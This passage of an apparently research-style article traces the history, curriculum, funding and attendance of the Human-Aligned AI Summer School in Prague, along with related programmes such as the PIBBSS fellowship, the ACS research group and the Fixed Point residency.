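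The theme on theory responded to the limits of "prosaic" alignment, work that focuses on current systems and methods. The organisers hoped that theory would give a deeper understanding and results that generalise better. The off-switch game, from the 2018 school, illustrates what theory can offer and what is uncertain about it. Its conclusions hold for any agent that fits its assumptions, whatever the agent is made of, but it is much less clear whether a trained language model fits them.

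The last theme, alignment in complex and multi-agent settings, began with the question of what an AI system should be aligned to. The organisers expected most realistic settings to have several stakeholders and many interacting AI systems, and thought any solution to alignment would have to work under those conditions. Aligning each system with its own user may not be enough. If thousands of assistants check a clinic's website every second for a cancelled appointment, each is doing what its user wants, but together they may bring the website down.

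This was close to Kulveit's own research. Filan (2024) interviewed him for episode 32 of AXRP seven weeks before the school, and introduced him as working on the mathematics of systems made up of both humans and AIs. They discussed hierarchical agency, the idea that an agent such as a company can consist of smaller agents with goals of their own. They also discussed active inference, a neuroscience theory that treats perception and action as two ways of reducing the mismatch between an organism's predictions and its experience.

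The multi-agent theme probably also did the most to distinguish the school from other alignment events that summer, though there is only one good comparison. The *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) took place on 21 July, the day after the school ended, with 129 participants and 11 invited speakers. Like the school, it covered interpretability and evaluations, in its case evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It also covered robustness, governance, oversight of systems that are hard for people to check, and "guaranteed safe" AI, which aims for proofs about how a system will behave. Its listed subjects did not include interacting AI systems.

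### Who spoke in 2024

The organisers' announcement has a section for confirmed speakers, where they noted that more would follow, and they promised a detailed programme shortly before the school. The record contains neither the names nor the programme, so it is impossible to say who had agreed to speak or who did. *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* mentions an archive of recordings from previous years, which would be the best evidence if it includes 2024.

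Leonard Bereska, a participant who had reviewed papers for large machine learning conferences, lists the school on a personal website under July 2024, which is evidence that it took place. Bereska had taken an online course on AI safety the year before and helped found an AI safety group in Amsterdam. This background is very different from Vardanian's in 2018, but two people are not enough to show that the school's audience had changed.

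### How the curriculum changed

The table below draws on different evidence for each school: an attendee's memory of the lectures for 2018, the subject of one talk and a list of things to know beforehand for 2022, and a plan for 2024. It may leave out subjects that came up.

| Subject | 2018 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what people want | Inverse reinforcement learning, cooperative games | Unknown | RLHF and DPO |
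| Side effects | Lecture | Unknown | Not announced |
| Evaluations | Not recorded | Unknown | Theme |
| Interpretability | Not recorded | Recommended background | Theme |
| Theory of agents | Bounded rationality, embedded agency, the off-switch game | Unknown | Theme |
| Complex and multi-agent systems | Cooperative games between one human and one robot | Unknown | Theme |
| Strategies for studying alignment | Not recorded | PIBBSS talk | Not announced |

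The biggest change was the arrival of language models. The examples in the 2018 lectures and the papers behind them were mostly robots and agents in tiny simulated worlds, because there were few general-purpose AI systems to study. By 2024 anyone could talk to one, and two of the new themes, evaluations and interpretability, are ways of examining existing models. Interpretability was more prominent than in 2022, when the organisers only recommended that people know roughly what it was.

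Inverse reinforcement learning and side effects are not among the announced themes for 2024, though a lecturer on theory could have covered either. The idea behind value learning remained. In 2018 the learner observed what people did and inferred why, and by 2024 it learned from people's comparisons of two answers. Comparisons are simpler to use, partly because nobody has to decide what counts as an action. But the learner still needs a model of how people choose. This is usually the same model as before, and it has the same weakness when people make systematic mistakes.

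The 2024 announcement does not include the special invitation to people from other sciences. The theme on complex systems still covered some of the subject matter of those sciences, but a year later the organisers were looking for newcomers with strong backgrounds in machine learning, mathematics or computer science.

*Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* announces the fifth school for 22 to 25 July and lists three themes, fewer than before. Technical research now included "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them. AI strategy was new as a main theme and covered governance, the economics of AI development and the risk that people gradually lose their influence to AI systems. The third theme, foundational frameworks, explicitly included bounded rationality again, along with theories of agency and cooperation between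 agents. The organisers announced ten speakers, including Kulveit, Kovařík and, by video link, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic. For the sixth school, from 13 to 16 July 2026, they promised a similar range of topics, again including complex systems.

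## Participants, money and the Prague research scene

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaker within Effective Altruism Funds that gives much of its money to AI safety, helped pay for the schools of 2022, 2024 and 2025. The 2022 grant was $110,000 for a four-day school with 150 participants, according to *April 2023*, the fund's report on its grants since January 2022 (Bergal, Zhang et al., 2023). The report names Gavenčiak as the applicant and dates the decision to March 2022. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are less certain because they come from secondary listings of the fund's grants.

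| School | Recipient | Grant | Planned participants | Grant per planned place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | CZEA | $110,000 | 150 | about $733 |
| 2024 | Epistea | $160,000 | 130 | about $1,231 |
| 2025 | Epistea | $115,000 | 120 | about $958 |

The fund's next report, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, covers May 2023 to March 2024, with a few awards from April, and does not list the 2024 grant. The simplest explanation is that the fund decided on this grant later in the spring, although thirteen grantees in the period covered did ask the fund not to publish their grants.

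The 2024 grant description gives the location as "Prague/Vienna", while the organisers' *Announcing Human-aligned AI Summer School* mentions only Prague. The organisers may not have settled on a city when they applied, or may have had some activity in Vienna in mind. The Vienna Alignment Workshop that July drew almost exactly as many people as were planned for the school, but no record connects the grant to it.

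The last column of the table shows the grant per planned place, which is neither the full cost of a place nor what a participant paid. The organisers may have had income from fees or other donors, and no budget is on record. The number of participants is also a planned figure, because applicants usually write the short grant descriptions when they apply, as Zhang and colleagues explain. If only 100 of the planned 120 people came in 2025, the grant was worth $1,150 for each of them. Without a budget, it is impossible to say why the grant per planned place rose by 68 per cent between 2022 and 2024 and then fell by 22 per cent.

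The 2022 school was still cheap for the fund, whose grant came to about $183 per planned participant for each of the four days. In early 2023 the fund gave $72,827 for a two-day workshop in Japan. The organisers planned to invite around 40 people, so that grant came to about $910 per person per day. Air fares probably account for much of the difference, because half of the guests were to be alignment researchers from Britain and the United States. But the comparison fits CZEA's 2018 argument that events in Prague cost less.

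The fund also had more money to give in early 2022. It raised its bar for grants at the end of that year, and Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier in 2022. The bar peaked around September 2023, then fell to roughly its level at the start of that year. The school therefore probably had to meet a higher standard in 2024 than in 2022, yet it received more money for fewer people. The fund managers must have thought reasonably well of it, although neither report contains an assessment of the school. The shortage of money may also explain why there was no school in 2023, but there is no record of whether the organisers applied for a grant.

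### How many people came

Nobody seems to have published an attendance figure for any of the schools. The closest is CHAI's statement that Filan spoke to about 30 students in 2018, which could mean the whole school or just the people who came to his talks. For 2019 there is no actual or planned attendance figure. The funders of the first two schools are unknown.

Planned numbers may not match actual attendance. In late June 2025, less than a month before that year's school began, the organisers still had places left and asked for help finding more participants, according to *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025*. They may have filled those places in the remaining weeks. They also had some extra money to support participants, which suggests that people normally paid at least some of their own costs, but the record doesn't include a fee for any year. For 2026, the organisers expected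 to fill most places by mid-June.

The number of applicants is also unknown, so it is unclear whether the organisers rejected most of them or accepted nearly everyone who met the requirements.

### The PIBBSS retreat

Researchers including Filan in 2018 and Bereska in 2024 travelled to Prague for the school. There is less evidence that the school brought whole groups, or that anyone stayed. The best-documented group is the 2022 summer fellowship run by PIBBSS, the programme for researchers from other sciences.

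The PIBBSS fellowship lasted twelve weeks, from about mid-June to early September. It paid 20 fellows $3,000 a month to work on alignment, with 14 experienced researchers as mentors. About five of the fellows were philosophers, four worked in physics or complex systems, four in neuroscience or cognitive science, and three in biology. The others came from economics, chemistry and computational social science. Many of them knew little about AI risk, so they spent six weeks in a reading group on the subject before the fellowship began.

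Fellows could choose to stay in Prague and work from a shared office, and PIBBSS helped with travel and accommodation. In June 2022 the LTFF granted the programme $180,200 to support more fellows than originally expected and a "local residency", presumably the one in Prague. There is no record of how many fellows stayed in Prague.

PIBBSS held one retreat outside Oxford at the start of the summer and a second near Prague a few weeks before the fellowship ended. The second was scheduled next to the summer school. The fellows presented their research and asked for feedback. They also heard talks on why parts of the alignment problem are hard, and practised "double crux", a technique in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. One disagreement was about whether representations play a fundamentally different role in human thinking than in the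 behaviour of cells. PIBBSS also invited mentors and a couple of outside guests.

This is good evidence that the school influenced when a group of researchers came to the Prague area, but weaker evidence that it was the reason they came. PIBBSS already had an office for its fellows in the city and shared people with the school. Gajdová, who helped announce the 2026 school, was one of the fellowship's organisers, and PIBBSS also thanked Gavenčiak, Kulveit and Kovařík for their help. PIBBSS might well have chosen a venue near Prague even without a school that summer. It gave a talk at the school but did not report how many fellows attended.

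### Finding collaborators

PIBBSS counted three to five long-term collaborations between fellows and mentors. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight considered the fellowship at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. Mentors mentioned finding people to work with as one of the main benefits. PIBBSS also believed it had made a significant difference to 12 of the 20 fellows, some of whom changed their research or took new jobs.

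The school may have contributed to these results, but twelve weeks with a mentor are a much more likely cause than a few days of lectures. PIBBSS does not connect any of the collaborations with the school.

A better clue comes from 2018, when many of the school's participants also took part in AI Safety Camp. Those who lived outside Prague had to travel there twice within about two months. The school may have encouraged some of them to join the camp, but the camp's teams were forming around the same time as the school, and some people had probably applied to both independently.

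The fund's managers thought events like this could change what people worked on. Explaining a different grant, for a gathering of contest winners, Bergal wrote that retreats "have a strong track record of getting people more involved with this work", especially when newcomers meet professionals. The school also brought newcomers and professionals together, so at least one collaboration probably began there. But no participant is on record as having met a collaborator at the school, perhaps because people rarely publish where they first met.

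### Moving to Prague

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) offered jobs or stipends to people who wanted to work on alignment in Prague, which the school did not. When Kulveit and Gavenčiak announced the group in 2022, a couple of months before that year's school, it was fully funded and about to hire researchers and a project manager. They could also supervise master's and doctoral theses at Charles University. They argued that working with them would harm an academic career less than independent research. A non-profit alongside the university group let them pay competitive salaries.

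ACS also worked on unusual problems, which gave researchers interested in them a reason to come to Prague even if they had never heard of the school. For its work on hierarchical agency, ACS wanted a kind of game theory that could describe a company's relationship with its own employees as well as with its competitors. Another project was about people whose wishes conflict. If a person is made up of several parts that want different things, "aligned with the person" can have several meanings, and AI systems built on different meanings may act very differently. Such a system might even have a reason to make the person more consistent, which ACS considered potentially dangerous.

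The Center for Theoretical Study's *Natural and artificial intelligence* lists six contributors to this research: Kulveit, Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm, Clem von Stengel, Nora Ammann and Marek Hudík. Kulveit and Gavenčiak helped organise the school. Ammann's known link is with PIBBSS, whose grants she had applied for. There is no evidence on whether the other three attended the school. ACS could easily have recruited there, since its founders were looking for staff in the summer of 2022 and planned for 150 people interested in alignment to attend that August. But there is no record of anyone joining ACS because of the school.

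In autumn 2022 Epistea opened Fixed Point, a house with up to 50 desks near Grébovka park, and ran a programme there called Prague Fall Season. Residents could stay for up to three months, with a stipend, a desk, and their travel and accommodation paid. Epistea's *Announcing the Prague Fall Season 2023* (2023) reports that the first season had 25 long-term residents and more than 300 international visitors. The organisers seem to have fallen a little short of the 30 to 60 longer stays they had hoped for.

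The season was for people interested in effective altruism and rationality in general, so not all the visitors were alignment researchers. Many had other events to come for. *2022 Czech Workshops* (Kingsley, 2025) describes four CFAR workshops in Czechia that autumn, the organisation's first regular workshops since the pandemic lockdowns.

Prague Fall Season (2022) also traces the idea to EAGx Prague, which most of the team had organised. They thought it was a shame that everyone had been in the city for only a weekend. Their case for Prague included the local community, the autumn events and the new alignment research group, but not the summer school. Epistea's *Announcing the Prague community space* (2023) also left the school out of the attractions it listed, though no school took place that year.

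There was no summer school in 2023, but Epistea expected 30 residents that autumn, five more than the year before, according to its call for short-term visitors. So Epistea could evidently fill a residency without a summer school beforehand. This is only weak evidence about how much alignment research in Prague depended on the school, because the 2023 residency was for teams working on rationality and on how people form beliefs, although projects could also be relevant to alignment.

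Participants who enjoyed a long stay did not always move to Prague. One from the 2022 season called Fixed Point the best office they had ever used and recommended the park and the cheesecake nearby, but by the time they wrote this, they had become a "Research Nomad" and were comparing it with offices elsewhere. Staying on also became more expensive for people without support in 2023, when Epistea began to replace its subsidies with a membership fee of 880 euros a month. The fee covered a desk and lunches, and Epistea offered discounts to those who could not afford it.

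Much more money went to permanent jobs than to the school. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group* records $706,000 for ACS in 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, with Epistea as the receiving charity. This was about six times the school's grant for that year and nearly twice its three LTFF grants combined. Epistea also received $103,822 on behalf of PIBBSS in March 2024, so receiving a grant does not always mean that it ran the project.

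A job at ACS no longer requires moving to Prague. In an October 2025 job advertisement, the group offered one- to two-year contracts in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area.
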